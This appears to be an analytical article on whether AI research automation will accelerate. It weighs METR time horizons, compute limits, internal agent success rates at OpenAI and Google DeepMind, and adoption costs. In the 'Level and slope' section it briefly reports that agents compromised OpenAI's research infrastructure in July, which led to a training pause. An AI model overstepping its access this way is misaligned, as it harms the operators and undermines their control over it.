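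The capability figure is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli calculates it from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Real models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. He also uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's suite to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. This estimate implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. METR chose those tasks to test AI models, and they may not resemble a research company's workload.

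### Shortages of computing power

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Companies also need chips to test ideas and train new models, and he says the model can't show whether a shortage of those chips would prevent an explosion. If past progress depended on more experiments as well as more staff, research inputs grew faster than headcount, which lowers the estimated returns. If inputs tripled each year, for example, the efficiency return would be 0.84, too low for an explosion, instead of 1.07.

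Lifland expects this shortage to severely limit the gains from automated programming. In his model, even unlimited programming labour would speed up software research only about 15-fold, because researchers would still have to choose which experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Better research taste would help more, since an AI that chose experiments five times as well would get five times as much from each chip. A fast explosion would therefore have to come mainly from AI's judgement, which is harder to measure than its programming.

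New methods also take time to apply, because a company often has to train another AI model before it benefits from them. When the AI Futures Project added these training runs to its forecasting model in August, the estimated probability of a very fast explosion fell.

If AI doesn't take over enough of the research soon, growth could slow instead. Lifland points out that research staff, like computing power, can't keep growing at current rates into the 2030s. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but the analysis behind this finding is redacted.

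## What does the curve say about real work?

Forecasts of runaway growth assume that AI can do the work of AI researchers. METR's chart shows how models perform on test tasks, which may be a poor guide to how well they do that work. Researchers have tried to measure AI's effect on real work by timing developers with and without it. But as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out, many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes such timings hard to interpret. AI companies can also look at what their own staff ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed.

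### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported success rates for agents working on real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI published a first version of this analysis in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI sorted tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks with no clear outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, whereas models get no human help in METR's tests.

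The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table takes some rates directly from OpenAI's November report and others from two articles that repeat its figures: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are much broader than others.

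| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code. At the rates in the table, increasing monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to half would raise the agents' overall success rate from 30% to 52%, even if they got no better at either kind.

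The mix did change in roughly this way. OpenAI found in September that researchers were using agents notably more than in January for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers had also begun to delegate more ambitious work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. We can't tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

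Google DeepMind published similar data for a single period in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The report concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, Argon solves only about half the tasks in one of the lab's internal tests. People still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out what has gone wrong in a training run.

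### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In November, the technologist and author Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, the predicted lengths would be roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI. Those predictions are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. By his count, the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

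For his OpenAI figure, Naam raised the agents' success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools they use. Without this adjustment, the gap would be wider.

Naam's figure is plausible, because METR's formula gives a similar answer when applied to OpenAI's two success rates for October. If the typical task in each group is in the middle of the group's range on a logarithmic scale, agents succeed on 46% of tasks of about 2.8 hours and 35% of tasks of about 5.7 hours. The curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is luck, because this calculation makes no adjustments and extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the data.

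The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is less secure, because he extrapolates the nine-hour figure from ECI scores. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. At a 50% success rate, METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, some 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated above. So the gap also depends on the success rate, though it is large at both 50% and 80%.

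Part of the gap probably comes from how each side estimates human working time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same problems. Naam acknowledges this and puts the difference at up to tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a tenfold difference would leave a 3.3-fold gap, and METR's range would leave a gap of between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies.

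The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* explains that its human times are estimates for a median AI researcher working without AI, while METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same model would have a shorter horizon on METR's scale.

### Level and slope

The 33-fold gap between tests and work is a difference in level, equal to about five doublings (log₂ 33 = 5.04). METR estimates that the horizon on its test tasks doubles every 3.6 months. If the horizon at work grows at the same rate, it will reach the current benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam similarly notes that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings.

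The slope matters more for a forecast. The table assumes that the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and that the gap is now 33-fold.

| Doubling time at work | Time to reach today's benchmark level | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months | 25 months | 63-fold |
| 7 months | 35 months | about 100-fold |
| 12 months | 5 years | about 170-fold |

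In the first row, the gap never closes, but it amounts to a fixed delay of a year and a half. In the other rows, the delay keeps growing. The gap would close only if agents improved faster at work than on the benchmark. With a doubling time of 3 months at work, closing it would take more than seven years.

Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, and these months were unusual. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and then restricted work with its most capable model.

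The growth rate also depends on how an analyst fits the curve. The next table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's rates for March and October. In the first row, the steepness of the curve (METR's β) differs between the two months. The second row uses the average steepness for both.

| Steepness of the success curve | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
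|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different in each month | 51 to 133 minutes | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| The same in both months | 37 to 150 minutes | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The same four percentages are compatible with growth as fast as METR's and with growth about a fifth as fast. The 80% figures in the first row are especially uncertain. OpenAI rounded its rates to whole percentages, and because of that rounding alone, the small rise could actually be a fall of a quarter or a more than twofold increase.

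There is a case for each row. In Alexander Barry's work for METR, a shared steepness predicted results on unseen tasks better, which favours the second. But real requests can fail for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability, such as a vague instruction or a broken tool. These failures affect short tasks as well as long ones and flatten the curve. If more than a fifth of all requests failed for such reasons, even the most capable agents could never reach 80% success at any length. An 80% horizon at work therefore partly reflects workplace conditions, so Naam's adjustment matters, and the horizon could grow slowly while ability grows fast.

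Naam has good evidence that the level is much lower at work. His claim that the growth rate is also lower could be right, but testing it would take another year or so of comparable figures from OpenAI.

### Tests closer to a job

Some benchmarks test agents on real work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

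That is a 16-fold increase in thirteen months, although the score can't triple from here. The increase is strong evidence that models have improved at more than automatically scored exercises. The exact pace is less certain because it depends heavily on one model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21%.

Epoch AI got a less favourable result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models did match a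 contractor at analysing a data centre.

METR's November report supports the same conclusion. METR extended the time-horizon chart and also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, where the models did worse than people.

METR has also compared what AI agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better buy. For the comparison, METR used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, a figure it calls very uncertain.

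Six AI models then started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, but many not very original. This test is harder than most because dozens of earlier improvements had used up the easy ideas. Newer models may do better.

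UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports on ShellBench, which tests agents on everyday office work using simulated emails, calendars, receipts and chats, including outdated information and phishing attempts. Its designers ran each task three times, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time, so someone would still need to check every payment.

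### Sudden effects from steady improvement

An agent can improve steadily for a long time before anyone has a reason to use it. Suppose a task takes $400 of a person's time. An agent's attempt costs $20, checking the result costs $100, and the person does the task after all if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average cost of delegating is

120 + 400 × (1 − p) dollars

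Delegating costs less than $400 once the success rate, p, exceeds 30%. It would cost $428 at 23%, OpenAI's March rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, and $336 at October's 46%. Doubling the success rate would therefore take sensible use from none of these tasks to all of them. Cheaper checking has a similar effect. If checking cost $20 instead of $100, delegating would save money at any success rate above 10%.

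Use of agents at OpenAI did rise abruptly. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay, then $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day in October. Between May and October, the agents' working time rose 11-fold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Tasks have different thresholds, so use across a whole company should rise more gradually than in the example. But a better model can take many tasks past their thresholds at once.

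The researchers value agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. These questions were hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but their answers suggest that AI can be useful well before it reaches an 80% success rate. Requiring 80% is sensible where mistakes do serious damage or are hard to spot, but far too strict where a researcher can start several attempts and discard the bad ones.

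Strict standards delay the effect on real work and make it more sudden. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the required standard but passed none of the tasks. If it improved by about ten points, it might still pass none or it might pass half, depending on which faults the improvement removed.

### Slow effects from fast improvement

One unreliable task can hold back the gains from improving the rest of a job. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey treats an agent's job as a sequence of tasks that must all succeed. If an agent does nine tasks with 99% reliability and a tenth with 50%, it completes the job 46% of the time. Making the nine tasks perfect would raise this only to 50%, while raising the tenth to 90% reliability would bring it to 82%. Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of the first nine tasks could therefore improve for years before the job changed much. Coey expects employers to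 reorganise jobs around such weak points, which would take time, but the gains could then come quickly.

Speed has a similar limit. If a research project takes ten days, six of them spent programming, and agents make programming ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 days. If they make programming a hundred times as fast, the project still takes about 4.1 days. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks and computing power to become the main bottlenecks. Its staff say they are still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, and they credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

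So far, agents seem to have had a modest effect on OpenAI's results compared with the growth in their use. On the company's own version of the ECI, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024, though the two indices may not be fully comparable. Models released this autumn are partly based on research from before the surge in agent use, so any larger effect may not have appeared yet.

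The change has been slower still in the wider economy. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

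Adopting an agent is harder for a business than starting one is for a researcher, because the business has to connect the agent to its records, decide who answers for mistakes and find people to check the work. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! about METR's result for Mythos Preview, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before.
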